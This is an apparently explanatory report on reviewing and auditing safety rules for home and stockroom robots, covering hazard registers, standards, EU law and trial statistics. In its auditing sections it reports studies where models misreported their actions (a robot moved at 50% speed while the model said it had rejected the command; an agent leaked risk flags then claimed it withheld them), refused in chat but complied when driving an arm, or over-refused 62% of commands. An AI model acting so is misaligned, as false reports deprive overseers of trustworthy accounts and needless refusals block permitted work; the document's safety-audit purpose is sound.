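| R1: Cleaning products go back in the cupboard under the sink, and the latch must click | Parent | K-07: toddler swallows drain cleaner | New latch | Passed ten times out of ten |
| R2: Stay a metre from the hob while it is lit | Parents, replacing two older rules | K-08: scald from boiling water | 1.5 kg weight limit | Passed with hob lit; not tested just after it is turned off |
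| | | K-09: toddler climbs on parked robot | Dock in the hall | Passed |
| | | K-10: tea towel catches fire | None | Passed |
| R3: Don't touch door handles without adult supervision | Generated list; source lost | None | None | None |
| None | Parent | K-11: robot gives toddler food containing peanuts, and she is allergic | None | None |

The peanut hazard, K-11, is the most urgent because nothing protects the child from it. On the earlier scale, a possible death expected once in 5 to 20 years scores 4 × 2 = 8, so the robot must not hand out food until someone reduces the risk. The parent responsible should first look for a better measure than a rule, such as keeping peanuts out of the house, and could then add a rule that the robot gives the child food only from her own shelf. Some hazards can't be fixed by instructing the robot, so a missing rule isn't always a gap. The leaking valve on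 the hob, for example, needs a gas engineer.

R2 has three hazards, so the parents have to test it against each one. It fails on K-08 because it stops applying when the flame goes out, while a pan of milk is still scalding hot and a small pan is light enough for the arm to lift. The parents need to bring back "take nothing off the hob". R2 works for K-10, the tea towel hazard, but it is the only measure, so one mistake about whether the hob is lit could start a fire. A towel hook on the opposite wall, with nowhere to hang towels near the cooker, would help even if the robot made that mistake. If the parents want to relax R2 so that the robot can help with the cooking, they will have to check all three rows again.

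R3 is an orphan, a rule with no listed hazard, but it may point to one that the list is missing. For example, if the robot can open the front door, the toddler could follow it into the street. The parent should walk round the house and consider each door before deleting the rule. If the front door is a real danger, it becomes hazard K-12, and a narrower rule about that door can replace R3. If none of the doors is dangerous, the parent retires R3 and notes the date and reason, so that whoever next loads a generated list can see why this family removed it.

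## Who reviews the rules, and what triggers a new review

Someone had to go through the kitchen's trace table to notice that nothing protected the child from peanuts. Standards and the law assign this kind of checking to particular people in a workplace, but in a home it happens only if a parent thinks of it.

### Maker, integrator and employer

An industrial robot should go through three risk assessments before staff work beside it, each by someone who knows more about the site than the previous assessor. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has one part for the robot's maker and another for the integrator, the firm that fits the robot with a gripper, sets its task and decides where it will work. The maker's part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery because the hazards vary with its use. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements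 — Part 2* (2025) covers the whole application, from design and installation to disposal. The employer then assesses the work as its own staff will do it.

ISO avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" in Part 1 because a developer can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot alone. Similarly, a robot's maker can test whether it obeys a rule in its constitution such as "do not block escape routes", but only someone who has seen the stockroom can confirm that the robot's map shows the right door as the exit.

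The example stockroom falls partly outside the standard. Part 2 doesn't cover the movement hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform, or loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. The example robot has wheels, and drain cleaner is often a strong base. An integrator could follow Part 2 carefully and never consider the robot crossing the forklift lane or the bottle of drain cleaner on the shelf. Both parts are also written for a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults, and the stockroom no longer meets that condition when a customer walks in.

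American employers now have a standard for some of this. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, announced in September, covers the responsibilities of companies that use industrial mobile robots in daily operation.

Standards change more slowly than a robot's software. Revising ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision added cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot, but Part 1 has no clause devoted to AI. A maker can replace a robot's foundation model overnight, so somebody has to review the rules far more often than ISO revises the standard.

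### At home, only the maker

The family gets only the maker's assessment. No integrator checks which cupboards the arm can reach, and nobody in the house is a safety officer.

The published standard for such robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers use as intended and under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. A maker can foresee toddlers, and perhaps broken latches, but not that this family's latch is broken. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial service robots. In June 2026 it was still a final draft awaiting approval. The draft that ISO circulated for voting in 2024 has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, with subclauses on design, safeguards, information for users and testing.

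Two other drafts could affect the example robot. The International Electrotechnical Commission is working on safety requirements for household robots, which the British standards body, BSI, released as a draft in January 2026 under the title *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft in April 2026, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, which would suit a maker who sells the same robot to families and to shops.

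Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision of ISO 13482 leaves the hardest problem unsolved. A factory can usually limit the task, the space and the people, but a home robot is little use unless it is safe around children, elderly residents, visitors, pets and clutter. People and robots also change each other's behaviour. For example, a toddler who discovers that the robot stops for her might make a game of running in front of it. Lee objects that the standard acknowledges such hazards but has no binding criteria or test methods for them.

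ISO does publish test methods for personal care robots, but the manufacturer chooses which tests to run based on its own risk assessment. A manufacturer that never thought of the running game won't have tested for it. Lee also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, have no systematic place in the groups writing the standard. Stricter criteria and a wider committee would both help with hazards that many homes share, but not with the latch.

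Some makers offer remote help instead. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) describes Neo, a US$20,000 robot from 1X that is supposed to fold laundry and load the dishwasher. For tricky tasks, a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset takes over. The employee can see whatever the robot does in the house, and the company records the process for future learning.

This is no substitute for a safety review, because the employee takes over when a task is difficult for the robot, and putting a bottle on a low shelf is easy. But the same arrangement could support one. On the first day, the employee could drive the robot round the kitchen while a parent answered questions about which cupboards lock, who visits and what the child can climb. An hour of this would give the parents a short register and the maker some facts that its engineers could not have guessed. It would also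 give a stranger a detailed tour of the house, which some families would refuse.

### The law in December 2026

Machines sold in the European Union come under a 2006 directive until *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The Regulation excludes some electrical household appliances, so the maker of a home robot must first work out whether it applies, which is simpler to do for the stockroom robot.

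Under the new rules, an outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. That description could well fit a checker that adds a rule to its own store after each incident. It less obviously fits a checker such as RoboGuard, whose model stays the same between updates but writes new formulas for each scene. A maker would be wise to settle with the assessment body before launch whether the requirement covers its checker.

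The Regulation also defines "substantial modification". In the original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the term covers changes made "by physical or digital means" after a product goes on sale. Software changes can therefore count if they affect safety and the manufacturer did not foresee them. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. Typing a site rule into a field the manufacturer provided for that purpose would probably not qualify. Replacing the model that checks the robot's plans with a cheaper one might, and the shop could then take on a manufacturer's duties without realising it.

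In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from most of the AI Act. It requires the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the Act's provisions on risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The aim is to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), but the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

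The same law narrows the meaning of "safety function" so that an AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and not if its sole purpose is convenience, automation or assistance. In the example robot, a separate model that checks plans against the constitution would have a safety function. The model that plans where to put things probably wouldn't, even though it chooses the shelf for the drain cleaner. A maker who puts the constitution in the planner's instructions and leaves out the checker might then argue that the robot contains no safety AI. The Commission would do well to close this gap in its requirements.

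The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for up to 18 months without its detailed requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP adds that the Regulation does not yet have harmonised AI standards, which a maker can follow to be legally presumed compliant. IBF Solutions says industry asked to postpone some requirements because standards were late. In the meantime, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For a maker of learned rules, the state of science would include the published evidence of how such rules fail.

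Employers have separate duties under national law. In Britain, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require an employer to review a risk assessment if there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid, or if the work has changed significantly. The regulations set no fixed interval, so the supervisor chose the six-month interval in row S-04.

### Changes that should trigger a review

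Busy staff find it hard to judge what counts as a "significant change," so a site needs a list of events that trigger a review of specific rows in its register. The entries below are invented examples.

| Trigger | Kitchen | Stockroom |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | An induction hob replaces the gas one. It has no flame for the robot to see, so the rule about a "lit" hob needs new wording (K-08, K-09, K-10) | An electric forklift replaces the gas one. It needs the tag that keeps the robot out of its lane (S-04), and battery acid becomes a hazard |
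| Layout | The charging dock moves from the hall to beside the cooker (K-09) | New racking hides more of the lane from the camera (S-04) |
| People | A cousin who can open the latch comes to stay (K-07) | Temporary staff start who have never worked near the robot |
| Task | The parents want the robot to help with cooking (K-08) | The robot starts unloading at the back door, where couriers come in |
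| Incident or near miss | A parent finds a pan on the edge of the worktop (K-08) | The supervisor finds a box inside the exit markings (S-03) |
| Model update | Every rule that the model has to interpret | The same, plus the map's labels for the two doors |

In the forklift entry, a rejected hazard comes back. The engineer struck out battery acid because the forklift ran on gas. If the register still records that reason, the supervisor will see at once that it no longer applies.

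Most of these reviews can be short. A family that thought every change needed a full analysis would soon stop doing any analysis. If the dock moves, the parent checks K-09 but doesn't need to review the peanut hazard. For the cousin's visit, the parent might spend five minutes trying the latch and asking about allergies, and keep the robot docked if in doubt.

A model update also triggers a review, because it can affect every rule at once. The robot looks the same afterward, so people at the site depend on the maker to tell them about the update. The maker should announce each update before installing it, describe what has changed, and let the site keep the old version for a few days. The parent then repeats the tests in the register, such as putting the drain cleaner away and waiting for the click.

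Delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault leaves people exposed to that fault. It would be better to install the update immediately and keep the robot to harmless jobs, such as carrying laundry, until it has passed the tests. Safety measures that don't depend on the model reduce the number of tests to repeat. For example, the arm's weight limit needs another test only if the update also changes the software that enforces it.

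### How long a constitution takes to read

Generated constitutions are far longer than the few rules the reviewer has had to check so far. The best-scoring one in the tests by Sermanet and colleagues has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters. Another from the project has 32 rules and 12,545 characters. The reading times below assume six characters per word, including the space, and 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for adults.

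| | 128 rules | 32 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | About 50,000 | About 2,100 |
| One reading | About 3½ hours | About 9 minutes |
| Pairs of rules | 8,128 | 496 |
| Reading each pair side by side | About 440 hours | About 4½ hours |

Reviewers have to consider pairs because two sensible rules can conflict, as "never stop in the forklift lane" and "always stop when a person is within a metre" did earlier. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list four times as long has about 16 times as many. Reading time increases even more because each rule in the long list is also about six times longer. Reviewers would have to keep rereading the rules, since nobody remembers 50,000 words of clauses and exceptions. At 40 hours a week, the 440 hours would take 11 weeks, and the maker may have updated the model by then.

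Checking rules in pairs also misses some conflicts. Suppose the stockroom has three rules: don't wait in the exit doorway, don't enter the lane while the forklift is moving, and stay a metre away from people. The robot is in the doorway, the forklift is moving, and a storekeeper is standing in the only other way out. The robot can obey any two of the rules by breaking the third, but it can't obey all three. A list of 128 rules has 341,376 possible groups of three.

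A language model could check the pairs of rules quickly and flag the doubtful ones for a person to read. If it flagged 1% of the pairs, the person would have 81 to read, which would take about four and a half hours, but nobody would see the conflicts the model missed. Computing a shield would reveal conflicts between rules written in temporal logic, which is a good reason to write a site's strictest rules as formulas and keep them few.

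A shorter constitution may perform somewhat worse. When Sermanet and colleagues' list of 32 image-based rules was nearly as short as this one, it averaged about six points less than the best list, and most of the gap came from adversary mode. The short list still looks like the better choice for either example site. A parent can read it in a few minutes and strike out the rule about door handles. Protection against a hijacked model is better left to the maker, who can test for it across thousands of robots.

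The maker could also keep the long list and show each site only the rules relevant to it. Once the rules are linked to hazards, the software can filter them, so the parents in the example would start with three rules instead of 128. Someone at the maker still has to review the rest, and an unlinked rule could interfere with a site rule the family wrote. The maker should therefore give the site's own rules priority, except where they would remove a protection that applies everywhere.

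### How well people check a model's work

All of this assumes that reviewers will notice a bad rule. There is little direct evidence on how well people review safety documents written by models, and what exists gives some cause for doubt. In the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, reviewers accepted 49 of 50 model-written accident scenarios for an aircraft brake, including 22 linked to hazards from other systems. They may have judged whether each scenario made sense rather than whether it was linked to the right hazard. This is easy to do when text is fluent and uses the proper vocabulary, as the invalid HAZOP worksheets in Lee and colleagues' tests did.

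It probably helps to ask reviewers for something more specific than approval. Asking a parent "What in this kitchen could this rule prevent, and when would it get in the way?" requires them to think about the kitchen, whereas "Is this rule acceptable?" is easy to answer with yes. If the parent has no answer to the specific question, the rule has no known purpose there. A supplier could also test how well reviewers catch mistakes by adding ten wrong rules to a list, such as one that names the loading door instead of the exit. If a reviewer finds six, the supplier has a rough idea of how many real mistakes get through. The supplier must then remove the four that the reviewer missed.

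As with a model's list of hazards, the supervisor should write down their own concerns before reading the rules.

### Approving rules that the robot writes as it works

No one can review a rule in advance if the robot writes it on the spot. The site can either approve the generator (the model, its instructions and the limits on what it may write) beforehand or have a person approve each new rule.

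A person can approve each formula in the system by Yang and colleagues because the rules are few and written before the task. This soon becomes impractical for a robot that responds to its surroundings. A robot that checks every ten seconds would make 2,880 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one in ten produced a new formula and the supervisor took 20 seconds over each, the supervisor would be reading lines such as G ¬go_to(aisle_1) for 96 minutes a day. Waiting for approval could also be dangerous, because the formula might be what keeps the robot away from the storekeeper crouching in the aisle.

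It makes more sense to decide by what a rule does and how long it lasts.

| New rule | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restriction | Stay out of aisle 1 while someone is crouching there | Nobody at the time; it falls within the approved limits |
| Lasting restriction | Never use aisle 1 | Supervisor, before the end of the shift |
| Exception to a site rule | Boxes may stand inside the exit markings during deliveries | Supervisor, beforehand, after reopening S-03 |
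| Restriction that blocks a protective action | Don't enter the aisle that leads out of the forklift lane | Nobody; the software rejects it |

The last row is there because an added restriction isn't always safe. If a robot holding drain cleaner adds a rule against touching the cupboard under the sink, it will have to leave the bottle somewhere else. The approved limits therefore have to list what the robot must always be able to do, such as leave the lane, clear the exit and put a dangerous object back. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at any time.

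Before a generator is approved, the integrator has to run it on scenes from the actual stockroom, with the forklift moving and parked, people in different aisles, and both doors on the map, and compare each formula with what the supervisor wanted. Reading the generator's instructions isn't enough, because it is hard to predict the formulas from rules as general as RoboGuard's three. If the generator makes no mistakes in 59 scenes chosen at random from normal working days, the integrator can be 95% confident that its error rate in such scenes is below 5%. At 288 formulas a day, that could still mean about 14 errors a day, so the arm's weight limit and the forklift tag have to stay. Rare scenes, such as a fire drill, need separate tests because a random sample will hardly ever include them.

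The approval covers one version of the model, one set of instructions and one layout. When any of these changes, the integrator has to rerun the scenes. Saved scenes make this easy for a shop, but a family has no integrator to do it. Until makers provide that service, a home robot should be allowed to add temporary restrictions within limits that the maker has tested, but should ask a parent before it keeps a rule or relaxes one. A parent can answer "May I leave cleaning products on the low shelf when the cupboard is full?" without knowing temporal logic.

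## Auditing learned rules as one audits a hazard register

Reviewers decide which rules a site should have. An auditor later checks whether the records are true, for example whether a cupboard recorded as latched has a latch that closes. The auditor should be someone who didn't write the register, because people tend to assume that a measure they recorded exists.

### A morning in the stockroom

An audit of the stockroom's register might take a morning.

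1. **Sample the rows.** The auditor picks every row that scored 8 or more before measures, and a few of the others at random.
2. **Find each measure.** Row S-04 lists a forklift tag that keeps the robot out of the lane, so the auditor looks for the tag on the forklift.
3. **Test it.** With the forklift parked in the lane and everyone standing clear, the supervisor sends the robot across. It should stop at the edge.
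4. **Look for hazards with no row.** The auditor puts the register away, walks round the stockroom listing hazards, and only then compares the two lists.
5. **Check the dates and signatures.** If the supervisor signed for a test of the tag in a week when the forklift was away for repair, the other signatures are doubtful too.

The walk round the site works just as well for learned rules as for rules a person wrote, because it starts from the room rather than from the rules.

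Sampling also works for learned rules. A constitution of 32 rules can be sampled much like a register with 32 rows. But with a guard such as RoboGuard, an auditor who reads only the general rules sees none of the formulas the robot acted on, so the sample has to come from the log. It could be perhaps 40 formulas from the past month, each with the map the model had at the time. If the supplier kept no log, the auditor can't do this check and should record that as a finding.

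An auditor can confirm that a tag is on a forklift by looking, but a learned rule can be in the supplier's file and never reach the model. The auditor should therefore also ask for the full text that the model received at a specific past time and look for the rule there.

Each date in the register needs a model version beside it. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Google released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model that plans a robot's tasks, in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August. A shop that tested its rules on that model in June would have needed to retest them on another model by September.

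A learned rule needs a different kind of test from a physical guard. An engineer can inspect a guard by measuring the gaps and pulling on the door, but nobody can tell from the wording of a rule whether the robot will follow it.

### How often models follow written limits

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) measured this with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Each of its 164 tests paired a generated picture with a written limit, such as a maximum lift of 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. The model had to point to the objects the robot could handle, and any point that landed on a forbidden object counted as a violation.

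Models available in September 2025 broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of the tests, even though GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The models had the most trouble with limits involving the robot's own gripper, such as whether an object would swing round when the gripper held it off-centre.

Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics version of Gemini on 200 examples in which the reasoning lists every object in the picture and marks each as allowed or forbidden before giving an answer. They then trained it further with a penalty for pointing at anything forbidden. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the others, and its reasoning was half as long. The examples came from the same process as the test pictures, though, so the training may help less with one stockroom's limits.

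By July 2026 Google's results were much better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report gains on a test of following physical limits and a test of detecting nearby people. Utomo gives the figures from Google's chart.

| Model | Safety instructions followed | Human proximity, at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
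| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

This is a large improvement in four months. But any site using the older model was relying on one that followed fewer than half of the safety instructions in this test, although its maker sold it for robotics. Even ER 2 fails about one instruction in 48 and one proximity test in 14. If it did the same in the stockroom, it would miss a storekeeper who came within a metre of the robot 50 times a day on three or four of those occasions. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 also accepts only one picture a second. A person at an ordinary walking pace covers more than a metre in that time.

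Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on the same day. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). All three would matter for a robot holding a bottle of drain cleaner in front of a full cupboard. Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate safety technical report. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme for robots, objects that the benchmark tests a model and does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is fair, and only trials at the site can answer it.

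More recent general models can still be dangerous when they control a robot arm. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. It counted both actual harm and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The researchers then added a written safety policy and checks on the task, on each action, and just before anything irreversible, such as opening the gripper. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the physical robot.

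### Why asking the robot is not a test

A supervisor who asks a model "Would you ever put a box in front of the emergency exit?" and records the answer as a pass has learned very little about how the robot will act. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a screwdriver in a toaster. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports pooled results for seven leading models in simulation. They refused 73% of harmful requests in text, 25% when they wrote a program for the robot, and 18 to 19% when they commanded the arm directly.

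*Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a similar test of six models. Four usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll, but no model refused any of the other requests more than 5% of the time. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tests models with software tools instead of robot arms, using 2,304 prompts. Again, a model's refusals in chat did not reliably predict its actions.

These experiments tested the models' own caution, and a clear site rule might work better. But the auditor has to test that rule through the software that runs the robot, with the arm moving and an empty box in the gripper.

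### What a stated reason is worth

Many checkers output a reason with each decision, but some of these reasons are false. Auditors may still be tempted to audit the reasons because they are easy to read.

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave several small models five written rules for a humanoid robot. One rule limited the robot's speed to 30% whenever someone was within a metre. In one logged case, a person stood 0.6 metres away and the operator asked for 50%. GPT-4o-mini sent the robot forward at 50% but replied that it had rejected the command.

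Office agents' reports can also contradict their actions. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, jointly tested agents handling sensitive data. TinyFish's *it did the job perfectly and leaked anyway* describes a run in which a model noted that internal risk flags must not reach a customer, sent them, and then reported that it had withheld them. An auditor who read only the text would have passed both cases, so the position of the box is better evidence than the text.

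The model's reasoning can still help explain a mistake. In one of Jindal and colleagues' tests, the robot's gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking rope. In its reasoning, the model misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule. It then identified the smoking part of the rope as the part to avoid, and pointed there. A designer could fix the misreading by rewording the request.

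It is harder to show that a reason led to the decision. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, the checker's answer gives the verdict first, then the reason and the rule number. A language model writes its answer in order, so the written reason can't have produced the verdict above it.

The same doubt applies to the knife demonstration. The checker rightly cited the rule against harming living things for the hand, but it would very likely have refused even without that rule. With the "fragile" banana, the cited rule may have caused the decision, or the model may have made the same decision anyway and matched a rule to it.

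### Taking the rule away

A stronger test is to remove the rule and run the same scene again.

| With the rule | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Goes ahead | The rule changes the decision |
| Refuses | Refuses | Another rule, or the model's training, is enough in this scene |
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | The model ignores the rule or doesn't apply it here |
| Goes ahead | Refuses | The rule is confusing the model |

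Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor should run each version perhaps 20 times. The auditor should replace the rule with a neutral sentence of about the same length, in case prompt length affects the result. The tests should use saved scenes, with the motors off, because a live robot without its safety rule is dangerous.

For the banana, the designer would remove entry 35, the rule about fragile items. If the checker then allowed the cut, narrowing that entry should solve the problem. If it still refused, something else would be the cause, perhaps a rule about knives. Overlapping rules can also hide each other's effects, so the designer may have to remove two or three at once.

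Sermanet and colleagues' benchmark includes a crude version of this test, which removes the whole constitution. In normal mode, the model's agreement with people was only about four points lower with no rules than with the best constitution, so the rules probably didn't change the verdict on most ordinary questions.

When training already covers a hazard, an auditor can learn more by changing a rule than by removing it. The auditor could tape a blue square to the stockroom floor and add a rule against putting anything on it. Nothing in the model's general knowledge makes a blue square dangerous, so if the robot used to put boxes there and now puts them elsewhere, the rule must be the reason. The exit markings would still need their own trials, since yellow lines under a pallet may be harder for the camera to detect than fresh blue tape.

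### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot breaks a rule with probability p each time the rule applies. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 independent trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n.

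| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the four models that caused no harm in Zhu and colleagues' 13 physical tasks. The result is promising, but a model that causes harm in one task in ten could easily complete 13 tasks without causing any.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the supplier then rewrites the rule, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested different wording.

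The trials also have to be independent, and repeated commands in one session are not. Bajrami and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini through the same 100-command session five times and counted 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations. An auditor who ran only the three clean sessions would have seen 300 commands without a violation and might have reported a failure rate below 1%. The average across all five sessions was 3.8 violations per 100 commands. Counting sessions instead of commands would be safer, but three clean sessions show only that fewer than about 63% of sessions have a violation.

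The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Bajrami and colleagues ran every model twice, once with the full conversation in its prompt and once with only the latest messages and a short summary. The safety rules were in the prompt both times. The counts below are total violations over five sessions.

| Model | Full conversation | Latest messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
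| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

These are small models and the first three are well out of date, but the change in both directions is a warning. A supplier who shortens the conversation history to save money has changed the system that the auditor tested, even though the rules and the model are the same. The two safety institutes found a similar effect when each built its own software for the same scenarios. In TinyFish's *agents that complete the task can still leak*, the best model was both correct and safe in 40% of runs in Singapore's version and 8% in Korea's. Simulated trials can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that some models that had worked smoothly in simulated scenes became too cautious in similar physical ones when people stood near the robot.

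Excessive caution should count against a rule. A larger Qwen model committed no violations in Bajrami and colleagues' simulation, but it refused 62% of commands. The auditor of the exit rule should therefore sometimes ask the robot to put a box just outside the markings, which it ought to do.

The auditor has to set the pass mark before testing. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot control models, takes its limits from physical references, safety standards, hardware limits or earlier benchmarks, never from the behaviour of the model under test. It also measures the margin by which a robot kept or broke each limit. In the stockroom, that margin would be the distance between the box and the line. Three hundred boxes that all landed two centimetres outside the line would pass, but such a small margin should still worry the auditor.

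### How much a rule counts beside a guard

Row S-03, the blocked emergency exit, lists the risk as low after safety measures are applied. One of those measures is a rule that a model has to follow, so the auditor must decide how much of the claimed risk reduction to accept.

There is a good case for giving rules some credit in the register. No guard can distinguish drain cleaner from cordial, so for many hazards a rule is the only thing that affects where the robot puts an object. If rules received no credit, the register would show the same risk with a well-tested rule as with none, and there would be little reason to test one. Registers already give credit for a supervisor's daily look round, which also depends on someone understanding and remembering an instruction. RoboGuard's tests and those of Zhu and colleagues also provide strong evidence that rules and checks reduce harm. Google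 DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but effective together.

Layered checks help only if they have different weaknesses. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and all three checks read the same written policy, so a policy that named the wrong door could mislead all four. A model may also misread a rule every time the same scene comes up, whereas a worn switch usually fails only occasionally at first, which gives someone a chance to notice.

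Even a failure rate of 1% may be far too high. Suppose the robot puts down 40 boxes a day near the exit, and only the rule keeps them outside the markings. At 1%, at least one box would end up inside the markings on about one day in three. Performance level d requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing by trials alone that a rule met that level would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years.

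Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, also tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A shop that relied on a rule read by such a model to prevent deaths in a fire would be going against this instruction. Google DeepMind had written that the earlier 1.5 models' ability to stop when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

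A reasonable compromise is to score each row first by counting only the safeguards that don't depend on a model. If the score is still 8 or more, the robot doesn't do the task, however good the rule is. If the score is lower, a rule that has passed its trials can reduce the likelihood by one step, but further rules read by the same model don't reduce it again. One step on the register's scale is a factor of about four or five. A failure rate below 1% would suggest a larger reduction, but limiting it to one step leaves room for conditions that the trials didn't include.

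Bajrami and colleagues similarly recommend fixed software for limits with a clear trigger, such as a distance or a boundary, and models only for what such software can't judge, such as whether someone looks distracted. Their robot has a separate positioning system, accurate to about two centimetres, that can enforce the edge of its workspace without the model. The stockroom could use the same idea to keep the robot's arm away from the exit.

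### An audit sheet for the exit rule

The sheet below covers the general rule "keep the emergency exit clear" for a robot with a guard like RoboGuard. All the entries are invented. Severity is 4 because a blocked exit could kill someone in a fire.

| Check | What the auditor found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Row S-03, blocked emergency exit; supervisor confirms it still applies | Pass |
| Versions | Model of 12 October; current layout; last review signed 2 November | Pass |
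| Rule reaches the model | Present in the full prompt of three checks from the log | Pass |
| Sample of formulas | 40 from November: 39 name the exit, one names the loading door | Fail |
| Trials on the robot | 300 requests over two weeks; no box inside the markings, closest 11 cm away | Failure rate below about 1%, but only with the loading door shut |
| Permitted tasks | 50 requests to put a box just outside the markings; robot completed 48 | Pass |
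| Rule removed, 20 saved scenes | Box planned inside the markings in 13 scenes without the rule, none with it | Rule changes the decision |
| Stated reasons | Model cited the rule in 19 of the 20 scenes | Noted; no credit |
| Measures that don't need the model | Markings visible; supervisor signed for 21 of 22 shifts; nothing stops the arm from reaching over the line | Fail |
| Score without the rule | 4 × 2 = 8; register lists the risk as low | Correct the register |
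| Hazards with no row | Delivery cage parked across the exit by a courier | Add a row |
| Decision | Robot carries no boxes to the exit end until the installer adds a position limit to the motion controller | Installer, by 18 December |
| Follow-up | Repeat the 300 trials with the loading door open, as it was when the model wrote the faulty formula | Supervisor, before boxes resume |
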